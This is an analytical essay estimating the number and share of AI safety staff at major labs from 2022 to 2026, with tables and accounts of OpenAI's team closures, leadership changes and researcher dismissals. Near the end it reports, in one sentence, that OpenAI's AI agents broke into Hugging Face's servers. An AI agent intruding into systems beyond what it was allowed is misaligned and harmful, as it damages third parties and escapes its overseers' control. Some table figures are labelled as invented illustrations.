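DeepMind had researchers working on alignment well before 2022, including Leike, but the usable count is from that year. In May 2022, two of its safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving, advertised jobs on both of the lab's alignment teams. The Alignment Team ran many small projects and looked for ways to align future systems. The Scalable Alignment Team ran fewer, larger projects to make the most promising methods work on the strongest models. The teams were hiring research scientists and engineers, as well as cognitive scientists to study how people judge a model's answers.

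Shah and Irving described the work and the jobs but did not give the size of either team. They said that more than 100 people had attended a two-hour alignment workshop inside DeepMind. Later that year, a member of the Alignment Team estimated that the two teams had about 20 to 25 full-time equivalents between them, far fewer than the number of people who had attended the workshop. The estimate excludes the lab's strategy and governance team, so it is a narrow count, fairly close in scope to Hilton's figure of 30 for OpenAI.

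Aschenbrenner thought an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers worldwide was plausible but generous. By that estimate, OpenAI and DeepMind together employed about a sixth of them.

### An estimate from names

When nobody has published a team's size, outsiders often count the names on its papers and posts. DeepMind's teams in November 2022 are a good test of this method because the result can be checked against a team member's count.

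The starting point is a post called *Clarifying AI X-risk*, about how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe. Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, a collection of the team's posts, lists it under 1 November with eight authors:

- Zac Kenton
- Rohin Shah
- David Lindner
- Vikrant Varma
- Vika (the username of Victoria Krakovna)
- Mary Phuong
- Ramana Kumar
- Elliot Catt

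Irving was not an author but had written the hiring post with Shah, which makes nine names.

The low estimate is seven people. It assumes that two of the eight authors were students, visitors or colleagues from other teams, and counts the other six plus Irving. The high estimate is 20. It assumes that all eight authors belonged to the Alignment Team and that the Scalable Alignment Team also had eight members, including Irving, which gives 16. It then adds a quarter for people who had not put their names to anything.

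The share also requires a figure for DeepMind's total staff. A range of 1,000 to 1,500 is an assumption here, not a count.

| Estimate | Safety staff | Assumed total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, from names | 7 | 1,500 | 0.5% |
| High, from names | 20 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Low, from the team member's count | 20 | 1,500 | 1.3% |
| High, from the team member's count | 25 | 1,000 | 2.5% |

Counting names alone identified nine people, fewer than half of the 20 to 25 there probably were. Even the high estimate, which allowed generously for missing people, only reached the bottom of the team member's range. The high estimate of the team's share based on names is also four times the low one, so a reader with only the names could not have detected a doubling of that share from one year to the next.

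A count of paper authors misses safety staff whose work has not been published. A DeepMind safety researcher who listed the teams' projects in 2022 described their interpretability research as "unpublished so far", so anyone working only on that would not have been counted. Such a count can also easily miss managers, recent recruits and engineers who maintain tools, and it will understate the number of safety staff at a lab that keeps sensitive safety findings private.

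Author lists can also overstate the number of safety staff. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT has 20 authors, but at least two of them, Christiano and Amanda Askell, had left the company in early 2021. Counting all 20 as OpenAI's safety staff in 2022 would include both, and adding a separate count for Anthropic would include Askell twice, since she had moved there. The list also mixes alignment researchers with people from other parts of the company, which is common when a project needs large models. DeepMind's safety teams likewise worked with other teams on many of their papers, including one on training the language model Gopher, and most of the people who built Gopher were not safety staff.

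These errors don't reliably cancel out. A team that publishes little will look too small, and one that collaborates widely will look too large, so a change in publishing habits can look like a change in staffing. Names on papers are most useful for setting a minimum team size, once someone has checked where each person worked at the time. For the period before ChatGPT, the employees' estimates are better evidence of team size, even though they are rounded and informal.

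## How many people worked on safety after ChatGPT

By Olson's count, about 373 people worked full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI in March 2026. They made up 3.4% of the four labs' combined staff of more than 11,000. Figures for individual labs range from 0.5% to 4.4% of staff, largely because some use the narrow definition of safety staff and others the broad one.

| Lab | Date | Safety staff | Scope | Total staff | Share |
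|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | August 2024 | 30–50 | Narrow, one team | – | – |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | 15 | Narrow, outside estimate | About 3,000 | 0.5% |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 40 | Narrow, outside estimate | About 1,900 (estimate) | 2.1% |
| Four labs together | March 2026 | About 373 | Unclear | More than 11,000 | 3.4% |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | About 200 | Broad | About 4,500 (March) | 4.4% |
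| Anthropic | 2026 | "Hundreds" | Broad | – | – |

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's main team for severe risks grew by 39% in 2023 and by 37% between January and August 2024, according to the team's own post, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*. Asked by a reader how big the team was, one member replied that any figure from 30 to 50 people was defensible, depending on who was counted. *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* says the team evolved from the lab's two alignment teams of 2022, so its growth can be compared with the earlier count of 20 to 25 people.

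Multiplying the two growth factors gives the total increase:

1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90

A team of 20 to 25 growing at these rates would have reached 38 to 48 people by August 2024, which fits the range of 30 to 50. However, the two counts are not fully comparable, because the 2024 team included Frontier Safety, which tested models for dangerous capabilities, while the 2022 count covered only alignment. The percentages also make the growth sound larger than it was. Working backwards from 30 to 50 people implies that the team added only about 14 to 24 in 20 months.

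It is unclear whether the safety team's share of Google DeepMind's staff rose or fell. Assuming the merged lab had 2,000 to 3,000 staff in 2024, the team made up 1.0% to 2.5% of them, compared with 1.3% to 2.5% at DeepMind in 2022. OpenAI roughly doubled its staff during 2023, so a safety team there that grew by the same 39% would have lost about a third of its share.

The 30 to 50 figure excludes Google DeepMind staff who worked on present-day safety or on making models robust against attack. Many of them belonged to Gemini Safety, which handled safety training for current Gemini models. Another team worked on aligning models with people who hold different values. The lab's broad safety staff therefore exceeded 50, by an unstated number.

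In the same discussion, a member of the team argued that the two kinds of work are not interchangeable, because most of the work of making today's models safe in practice has little relevance to problems such as misalignment. They guessed that a team doing only this practical work would make research progress about ten times more slowly. If so, hiring 50 people to make Gemini refuse harmful requests would raise the broad share but do little for the problems that the narrow share is supposed to track.

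The team later moved some way towards the opposite view. Shah and Farquhar (2026) explained in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the team had avoided Gemini's current priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed poor analogies for future risks. It had since come to think that today's models were probably similar enough to future ones that progress on aligning them would carry over. In a new area of work called Deep Alignment, the team now develops methods with the Gemini teams and puts them into production. An engineer doing this work might have counted only as broad safety staff in 2024 but could count as narrow safety staff in 2026 without changing jobs.

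Shah and Farquhar gave no headcount, and a count of their team alone would now miss more of the work than it would have in 2024. The team used to do much of Google's Frontier Safety work, but by July 2026 that work was spread across many teams. Suppose the team had 60 people, and 80 people elsewhere each spent a quarter of their time on severe risks. The work would amount to 80 full-time jobs, but a count of the team would give only 60. If 20 specialists on the team had previously done the work now shared among those 80 people, the team's headcount would have fallen from 80 to 60 even though the amount of work had stayed the same.

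### Narrow safety staff in 2025

An outside survey of AI safety organisations in September 2025 estimated that 40 full-time equivalents worked on technical safety at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. It left out Microsoft and xAI. A separate list of people working on governance and policy gave OpenAI and DeepMind ten each but had no entry for Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI.

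These estimates are probably too low. The survey's author made an intuitive guess after looking at team pages, professional profiles, research agendas and publications. This method can miss people, as can counting the names on papers, which found fewer than half of DeepMind's alignment staff in 2022. The survey's estimate of 30 people at Google DeepMind matches the bottom of the team's own range from a year earlier, when the team was growing quickly, and one reader of the survey thought the true figure was above 40. The author accepted that the estimates for Google DeepMind and Anthropic might be too low, and that they missed staff who worked on safety part of the time.

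The survey also can't measure growth inside a lab. Its historical curve assumes that each organisation was always its present size, so DeepMind appears with 30 safety staff in every year since 2010. The curve rises only when someone founds a new organisation.

Still, the estimates are useful as a low figure for the narrow share. By these estimates, 0.5% of OpenAI's roughly 3,000 staff and 2.1% of Anthropic's roughly 1,900 worked in technical safety. Doubling the estimates to allow for people the survey missed gives 1.0% and 4.2%.

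### OpenAI

In October 2023 OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, which would test models for catastrophic risks, forecast those risks and work out how to protect against them. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a post by a colleague, named the team's leader, Aleksander Madry, and two early members. Three people would have been 0.4% of OpenAI's staff at the time, but this is a minimum because the team had only just begun to recruit. Between then and August 2024, at least ten people left OpenAI's research on longer-term risks (Fortune, 2024).

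A much larger figure emerged in May 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified that about 200 people worked on safety at the company, according to live updates by Lopatto and Field (2026). His evidence is valuable because he had inside knowledge and was speaking in court. But he was also a director of the company on trial, so he had no obvious reason to define safety work narrowly.

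*About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the groups that Kolter described:

- Safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations.
- Preparedness, which deals with OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks.
- Alignment, which helps train models to follow human values.
- Model policy, which writes the document setting out how OpenAI's models should behave.
- Other teams that carry out investigations.

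Alignment and preparedness fit the narrow definition. Model policy and investigations fit mainly the broad one, and safety systems probably includes some work of both kinds. Kolter's total is not broken down by group, so the table below uses an assumed 40 people for each, counting all the investigation teams as one group. It also includes an invented security department of 100.

| Groups included | People | Share of 4,500 staff |
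|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 40 | 0.9% |
| Alignment and preparedness | 80 | 1.8% |
| Also safety systems | 120 | 2.7% |
| Also model policy and investigations | 200 | 4.4% |
| Also security | 300 | 6.7% |

In this example, OpenAI's safety share rises more than sevenfold from the first row to the last, although the people and their jobs stay the same. Only the 4.4% is based on a real count of safety staff, and it is a safety figure from May divided by a staff total from March. If OpenAI had been hiring fast enough to reach its planned 8,000 staff by December, it would have had nearly 5,300 by mid-May, and the share would have been 3.8%.

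If Kolter's 200 included all of OpenAI's narrow safety staff, they were at most 4.4% of the company. By the employee estimate for August 2022, alignment researchers alone were about 10%. If all 30 of those researchers were doing safety work, the narrow share had more than halved. On the critic's figure of ten, the share was 3.4% in 2022 and could have stayed level since. Kolter also said that other teams had taken over some research from two groups OpenAI had dissolved, and his total may leave out people on those teams.

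Later counts may use different team boundaries. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which the company denied. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said that the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. A count of "Preparedness" members before and after that summer could show a large fall even if all of them still do the same work.

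### Anthropic

Anthropic said in 2026 that hundreds of its staff worked on safety, finding and fixing weak spots in its models, according to TNW's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900. Anthropic would have had roughly 4,000 employees in the middle of the year if it grew steadily, so the share could be anywhere from 5% to 22.5%. The lower end would be close to OpenAI's share, and the upper end about five times as high.

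The company's description of people who look for weak spots and fix them suggests a broad definition. It could include the teams that test models for dangerous capabilities, engineers who build filters, and the safeguards staff who deal with customers' misuse. It less obviously covers interpretability researchers, whose work may not involve fixing anything. TNW reported that Anthropic also recruits specialists in sensitive subjects to probe its models' defences before each launch. If they work on short contracts, they add to its safety work but not to its headcount.

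The survey's estimate of 40 is a rough guide to the size of Anthropic's narrowly defined safety staff in 2025, although it does not separate alignment from interpretability. The company grew from about 1,900 people that autumn to 5,300 in September 2026, so it would have needed about 112 such staff to keep their share at 2.1%. It may well have reached that number, since its own figure of "hundreds" is consistent with that, but most of those people could equally be enforcement and safeguards staff.

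Anthropic's employees count as safety staff only if safety is their main job, whatever the company's reputation. The same rule applies to the people who left OpenAI to start it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*, wrote that the company has a "mission-obsessed culture" and that its founders' worries about existential risk had hardened into a kind of ideology. Many of its engineers and salespeople may have joined because of those worries, but they are not counted here unless they work mainly on safety.

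### Olson's count of four labs

Olson wrote in a column of 18 March 2026 that the people responsible for AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives the figures as roughly 373 people out of more than 11,000. Safety's share was therefore at most about 3.4%, and would be 3.1% if the total were 12,000.

According to Mentat, the column did not define a safety role or disclose how Olson counted, so the total could reflect a narrow or a broad definition. Because it includes only people who work on safety full-time, it leaves out those who do so for part of the week, and probably many engineers in product teams.

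Mentat also mentions about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, but names no source for either number and doesn't make clear whether they come from Olson's count. Kolter's testimony supports the OpenAI figure. The xAI figure is weaker, and any count there would soon be out of date, given how many of the company's founders had left.

If Olson's total included both numbers, about 170 people were left for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Subtracting Google DeepMind's own estimate of 30 to 50 would leave 120 to 140 for Anthropic. But that estimate was 19 months old and Google DeepMind's team had probably grown, which would make Anthropic's number lower. Such a number is hard to reconcile with "hundreds" unless Anthropic was using a wider definition or had hired quickly since March.

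The share also varied between labs around the pooled 3.4%. On the same assumptions, the 200 people working on safety at OpenAI were 4.4% of its 4,500 staff, while the 173 at the other three labs were about 2.7% of roughly 6,500. Leaving out Meta and Microsoft also affects the result, but we can't tell in which direction without a count of their AI divisions.

The staff total may also be out of date. In February Olson said Anthropic had roughly 2,000 employees, but if the company grew steadily between the dates in its prospectus, it had about 3,100 by mid-March. If the column's total included the 2,000 figure, the true total was around 12,100.

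Applying different definitions to the 373 shows how far the result could move:

| Change to Olson's count | Safety staff | Total staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Anthropic at 3,100 staff instead of 2,000 | 373 | 12,100 | 3.1% |
| Only alignment and preparedness at OpenAI (80 people, invented) | 253 | 11,000 | 2.3% |
| A broad count of 300 at Anthropic (invented) instead of 130 | 543 | 11,000 | 4.9% |

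The last two rows are illustrations, not estimates. Full-time safety staff were a low single-digit share of these companies under all four definitions, which suggests that Olson's conclusion is more reliable than her exact percentage. Her figure is precise enough to support "a few per cent" but not to distinguish 3.4% from, say, 4%, so it is a poor starting point for a trend.

Three days after the column appeared, the press reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce. Mentat took this as a sign that hiring to improve AI capabilities was speeding up while safety's share remained small. The plan could lower that share, since OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff among 8,000 employees to keep it at 4.4%. But most of the jobs OpenAI advertised in March were outside capabilities research, especially in sales. If OpenAI's safety share falls this year, hiring in sales may contribute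 more to the fall than hiring in capabilities research.

### What job advertisements can show

Job postings are a rough check on the direction of these counts. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, runs a job board for roles that could help reduce the largest risks from AI. In early 2025, it wrote in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. Both changes fit the other evidence, since OpenAI lost many of its long-term safety researchers in 2024 while Google DeepMind's team was growing.

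Early in 2025, Google DeepMind's safety team was looking mainly for engineers, and it expected a more even split between engineers and scientists later in the year. It was also forming a new group to make deployed models safer by studying their internal workings, according to *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied Interpretability Research*. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that the team was hiring again, for multiple roles across all its areas of work.

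Anthropic's job advertisements in 2026 suggest that its broad safety staff was growing. TNW described openings for enforcement analysts who would stop people using Claude to build weapons, run scams or commit cybercrime. Separate openings covered "Radiological & Nuclear Harms", chemicals and explosives, and financial fraud. The jobs paid in the mid to upper $200,000s and didn't involve coding. Although the nuclear analyst works to prevent a severe harm, the job is better counted as broad, like the fraud analyst's, because it involves policing how customers use the model rather than research or testing. OpenAI was meanwhile advertising a job that is more likely to count as narrow, for a researcher on biological and chemical risks, with a base salary of up to $445,000.

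In November 2026 the 80,000 Hours job board listed 39 open roles in safety, policy and security at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI. Anthropic had about 7 such openings for every 1,000 employees. OpenAI had about 6 if it still employed 4,500 people, or between 3 and 4 if it had already reached its target of 8,000. Because these figures mix alignment researchers with policy staff and security engineers, they are a better measure of the breadth of safety hiring than of work on severe risk.

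OpenAI had around 700 openings in March. If it had a similar number in November, these 28 roles were about 4% of the total, close to safety's 4.4% share of its staff in the spring. Hiring in those proportions would leave safety's share roughly unchanged. This estimate is uncertain, though, because the job board leaves out roles its editors think would do little to reduce the largest risks.

Job openings show how many people a lab intends to hire, but the size of its staff depends on how many it actually hires and how many leave. Suppose a safety team of 40 advertises 12 jobs, fills eight of them and loses ten people in the same year. It ends with 38 people, although the advertisements suggested it would grow by 30%. A team that loses more people may also advertise more jobs. Farquhar and Shah noted that former members of Google DeepMind's safety team now work at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some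 of Google DeepMind's vacancies are therefore probably for replacements. When someone moves from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, the advertisement for a replacement and Anthropic's new employee both look like growth, but the two labs' combined safety staff stays the same size until Google DeepMind fills the vacancy.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety team used one application page for all its roles in the United States and another for all those in Britain. In 2025 it planned to keep the first round of applications for later hiring. Someone counting advertisements would have found one or two when the team might have wanted a dozen people. Such counts may also miss senior posts, because employers often tell 80,000 Hours that they want experienced people for positions they do not advertise.

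The 80,000 Hours job board posted an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 a month in 2024, a rise of 67%, but changes in the board don't necessarily reflect changes in the labs. Some of the rise came from real demand. However, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had become better at finding jobs and had sometimes made the wrong decision about which ones to include. Most of the growth may also have happened outside the labs, since non-profits posted more of these jobs than companies did for most of the period.

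Advertisements also miss internal transfers entirely, since a lab can move researchers into or out of alignment without posting a single job.

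## What OpenAI's reorganisations did to its safety staff

When a lab closes a safety team, the number of people working on safety may fall by the size of the team or not at all. A reorganisation changes which team or manager holds the work, and a cut reduces the people or budget assigned to it. One announcement can contain both. Four questions help to separate them:

- Did people leave the company or move to other teams?
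- Did the company fill the vacancies?
- Who took over the work?
- Did the work's budget or authority change?

The safety share of staff does not change when a safety researcher moves to another team and keeps doing the same job, but it falls when one leaves the company, until a replacement arrives. Who takes over the work also matters, because a company can assign it to people who have little time for it. Headcount does not measure authority either, and a safety team that can delay a launch has more influence than a team of the same size that can only comment on it.

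Team names can go out of date quickly. Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. By December OpenAI had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the division with three teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems would work on releasing models safely, Superalignment on aligning AI more capable than people, and Preparedness on assessing models' risks.

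The later changes give a mixed set of answers:

| Change | People | Vacancies | Work | Budget or authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment dissolved, May 2024 | Both leaders and several members left, others moved | Leaders not replaced | Partly continued in other teams | Promised compute never arrived |
| AGI Readiness disbanded, October 2024 | Leader left, others moved | Leader not replaced | Other departments | Unknown |
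| Mission Alignment disbanded, February 2026 | All moved, leader left in July | Leader not replaced | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safety merged with research, July 2026 | Head of safety systems left | Filled from inside | Same teams | Safety now reports to a research executive |
| Preparedness changed, July 2026 | Head moved, no reported job losses | Several leaders share the work | Existing teams | Disputed |

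### Superalignment

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's compute. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI failed to provide it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

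Other safety staff had already left. The Decoder, summarising a Vox report, counted at least seven departures since November 2023 among staff working on AGI safety. Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders had resigned, as well as the two leaders. OpenAI had dismissed two members of the Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. These dismissals are weak evidence about OpenAI's safety budget, but they also reduced its safety staff.

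Some of those who stayed moved to teams where they could work on similar projects, according to *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). The newsletter Obsolete reported that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and its alignment lead, left for Anthropic in August. OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, in July 2026, but it is unknown how many of the team's vacancies the company filled.

OpenAI also created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise its board on critical safety decisions. The original members included Schulman, Preparedness head Aleksander Madry and safety systems head Lilian Weng. All three left those roles within six months. The committee may have given safety concerns a clearer route to the board, but it added no researchers.

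### Kokotajlo's estimate

Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, joined OpenAI in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. That August, he told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained, a fall of about 47%.

He defined AGI safety narrowly, as research on preventing a future, much more capable system from causing a catastrophe. This left out people who worked on the safety of OpenAI's existing models, and it is unclear how many of the Preparedness staff he included. He relied on his own knowledge of his colleagues. He had left the company four months earlier, but still had friends there doing this work.

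An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman in reply that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", believed in its scientific approach to risk and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. The spokesperson did not address the numbers.

The published names support Kokotajlo's estimate, which implies a loss of 14 people. Goldman listed eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, and The Decoder's list adds another five, for a total of 15. A few of the 15 may not have been in Kokotajlo's original group, but he does not seem to have exaggerated.

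His figures may leave out new hires, though, because he said only how many of about 30 existing staff remained. If OpenAI had recruited six AGI safety researchers in the meantime, it would have had 22, and the fall would have been 27%.

Kokotajlo gave no figure for total staff. OpenAI had about 770 people in late 2023, and steady growth to 3,000 in November 2025 would have taken it to roughly 1,300 by August 2024. With no new hires in the AGI safety group, the calculation is:

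| | Start of 2024 | August 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI safety staff | 30 | 16 | −47% |
| Total staff | 770 | 1,300 (estimate) | +69% |
| Share of total staff | 3.9% | 1.2% | −68% |

The share fell by about two thirds because the group shrank while the company grew. Even if nobody had left, the company's growth would have lowered the share to 2.3%. To maintain its share, the group would have needed about 51 people in August, 35 more than it had. Departures account for 14 of those 35, and OpenAI would have had to add the other 21 as the company grew.

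Safety staff's share of OpenAI's workforce in August is uncertain because the company's total headcount at that time is uncertain. The share would be 2.1% if OpenAI had not grown since late 2023, and 0.8% if it already had 1,900 staff. In either case, the share fell by at least 47%, unless OpenAI had hired replacements.

An earlier estimate suggests that much of the fall in safety's share came from the company's growth. Jacob Hilton's estimate for August 2022 was also 30 people, about 10% of a much smaller company. The groups differ, since Hilton counted alignment researchers, including those who worked on current models, and Kokotajlo's own work was in governance. If they were roughly comparable, the share had dropped from 10% to 3.9% before the 2024 departures began.

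Kokotajlo did not think the departures were coordinated. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. He also described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research on AGI risks, which would make counts based on paper authorship less reliable.

### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. Obsolete reported that OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team and that other departments absorbed it. Brundage wrote in his resignation announcement that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving.

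Brundage left, and nobody replaced him. The rest of the team moved to other teams, at least at first, but neither the team's size nor its members' later jobs are public, so the effect on headcount can't be calculated. Under the narrow definition of safety staff, the effect might have been close to zero even if the whole team had resigned, because its job was to advise the company on its readiness for AGI.

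Closing the team could still have reduced its members' authority. An adviser with a team can commission work and present the results to executives, while the same people spread across departments answer to managers with other priorities. Brundage's complaint about publishing suggests that the team's influence was limited even before it closed.

### Mission Alignment

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 25 September 2024 that Joshua Achiam would lead a new Mission Alignment team. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the company had closed the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments, according to *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026). Achiam became "chief futurist".

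Mission Alignment had a different job from Superalignment, though The Next Web described it as Superalignment's successor, which makes its closure sound like the end of OpenAI's main long-term safety research. According to Data Phoenix, Mission Alignment was meant to help explain OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, though it also worked on keeping the company's operations consistent with that mission. Ropek quotes a company description that gives more weight to making systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". On the available evidence, it's safer to count the seven as broad safety staff.

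Even if all seven transferred staff had stopped doing safety work, OpenAI's broad safety share would have fallen by only 0.16 percentage points, because the company had 4,500 people. The reports do not say which teams the seven joined.

Achiam resigned in July 2026, five months after changing jobs within OpenAI. A count of the closed team's members would have listed him as reassigned in March but as departed in August, so a single count isn't enough to show what happened to them.

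### The merger of safety and research

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. Zeff, a reporter at Wired, obtained a memo in which Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that all the safety teams would report to Glaese. Glaese's job expanded from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

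The Next Web reported that OpenAI was still looking for a permanent replacement for Heidecke at that point. By mid-August the company was calling Jain "our head of safety", so it seems to have filled the vacancy internally, at least for now. An internal promotion still leaves total safety staff one lower unless the company also hires someone for the promoted person's old job.

The reports mention no wider job losses. Zico Kolter's figure of about 200 safety staff dates from two months before the merger, so it can't show whether the number changed afterwards. Gizmodo mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders but found no direct evidence that the company was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

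According to Chen's memo, OpenAI was training models at a "much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner, which increased the demands on safety and made coordination harder. If the number of launches doubles and the safety teams stay the same size, each launch gets half as much of their time. Safety headcount would stay level, and safety's share of resources might too, but each product would get less testing.

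The clearest change was in safety staff's authority. Chen argued that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Engineers who join during training can change how a model learns, but once it is finished they may only be able to add filters or ask for a delay.

Critics quoted by The Next Web replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to block a launch. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, noted that the safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen. The executive responsible for producing better models therefore sits above the people who may want to hold a model back. The merger could have increased safety's influence on training while weakening its ability to stop a release.

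### Preparedness

The Preparedness team had three known heads in less than three years. Madry set it up in 2023, and OpenAI moved him to a different role in research in July 2024 (Palazzolo, *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*). Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over but stepped down in the spring of 2025 to become what he called an "intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare. About ten months later, in February 2026, Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic to lead Preparedness.

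OpenAI had changed the team's structure during that gap. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those responsible for evaluations and for safety mitigations. Governance had passed to the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee led by Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. According to CTech's summary of the report, *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, OpenAI had split the team's responsibilities among existing groups, with different groups handling cybersecurity and biological risks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the restructuring would create "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

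An OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). Engadget corrected its article and apologised. It understood that the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW kept its original article but added an account of the denial above it, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

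Preparedness work continued, with separate senior leaders responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, an arrangement TNW described as undisputed. It is also undisputed that Scandinaro left the top job, and he reportedly moved to research on AI that improves itself. The dispute is about whether the people doing the work still formed a team. Either view could be defended, because several leaders were in charge of separate subjects with no head of Preparedness above them, and particularly since OpenAI had described a similar division of labour 16 months earlier.

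Neither version establishes that OpenAI cut safety staff. Engadget's original article mentioned "staff cuts", but TNW found that nobody appeared to have lost a job. If everyone kept the same duties, safety's share of staff did not change. TNW's stronger criticism was that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. A model that is fairly safe on both biology and cybersecurity could still be dangerous if it combined the two, and someone has to be responsible for noticing that.

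### Which leaders OpenAI replaced

Looking at the posts one by one shows a pattern that is hard to see in the individual stories:

| Post | Previous holder | Date | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and safety | Willner | July 2023 | None |
| Superalignment | Sutskever and Leike | May 2024 | None |
| Preparedness | Madry | July 2024 | Candela |
| AGI Readiness | Brundage | October 2024 | None |
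| Safety systems | Weng | November 2024 | Heidecke |
| Preparedness | Candela | Spring 2025 | Scandinaro, from February 2026 |
| Mission Alignment | Achiam | February 2026 | None |
| Safety systems | Heidecke | July 2026 | Jain |
| Preparedness | Scandinaro | By August 2026 | Leaders for separate risks |

OpenAI kept appointing people to run safety systems, which it needs whenever it releases a model. It closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness, which dealt with systems that did not yet exist, instead of appointing new leaders for them. This fits Kokotajlo's account of a company losing interest in long-term research. But a list of managers doesn't show how many people worked under them, so OpenAI's safety staff, broadly defined, could still have been large and growing.

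Several other people in related jobs left too. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage. Agarwal left in July 2026, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left by mid-August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The article also reported that OpenAI's chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy had all left within about a month. Because executives were also leaving other parts of the company, the departures of safety leaders are weaker evidence that OpenAI was retreating from safety in particular.

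### The dismissals and resignation of autumn 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It added that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details of the alleged breach.

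The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate how its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

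Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, that they had worked within the norms of the time and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The public evidence does not settle whether the dismissals enforced a rule about information, as OpenAI's account implies, or punished normal safety work, as the letter implies.

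All three belonged to the narrow safety staff. Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning, Wang helped lead work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), and Balesni tested models for misalignment. They were 1.5% of the roughly 200 people Kolter had counted in May. They would be a fifth of the 15 technical safety staff in an outside estimate for 2025, though that estimate was probably too low. It is unknown whether OpenAI has refilled their posts.

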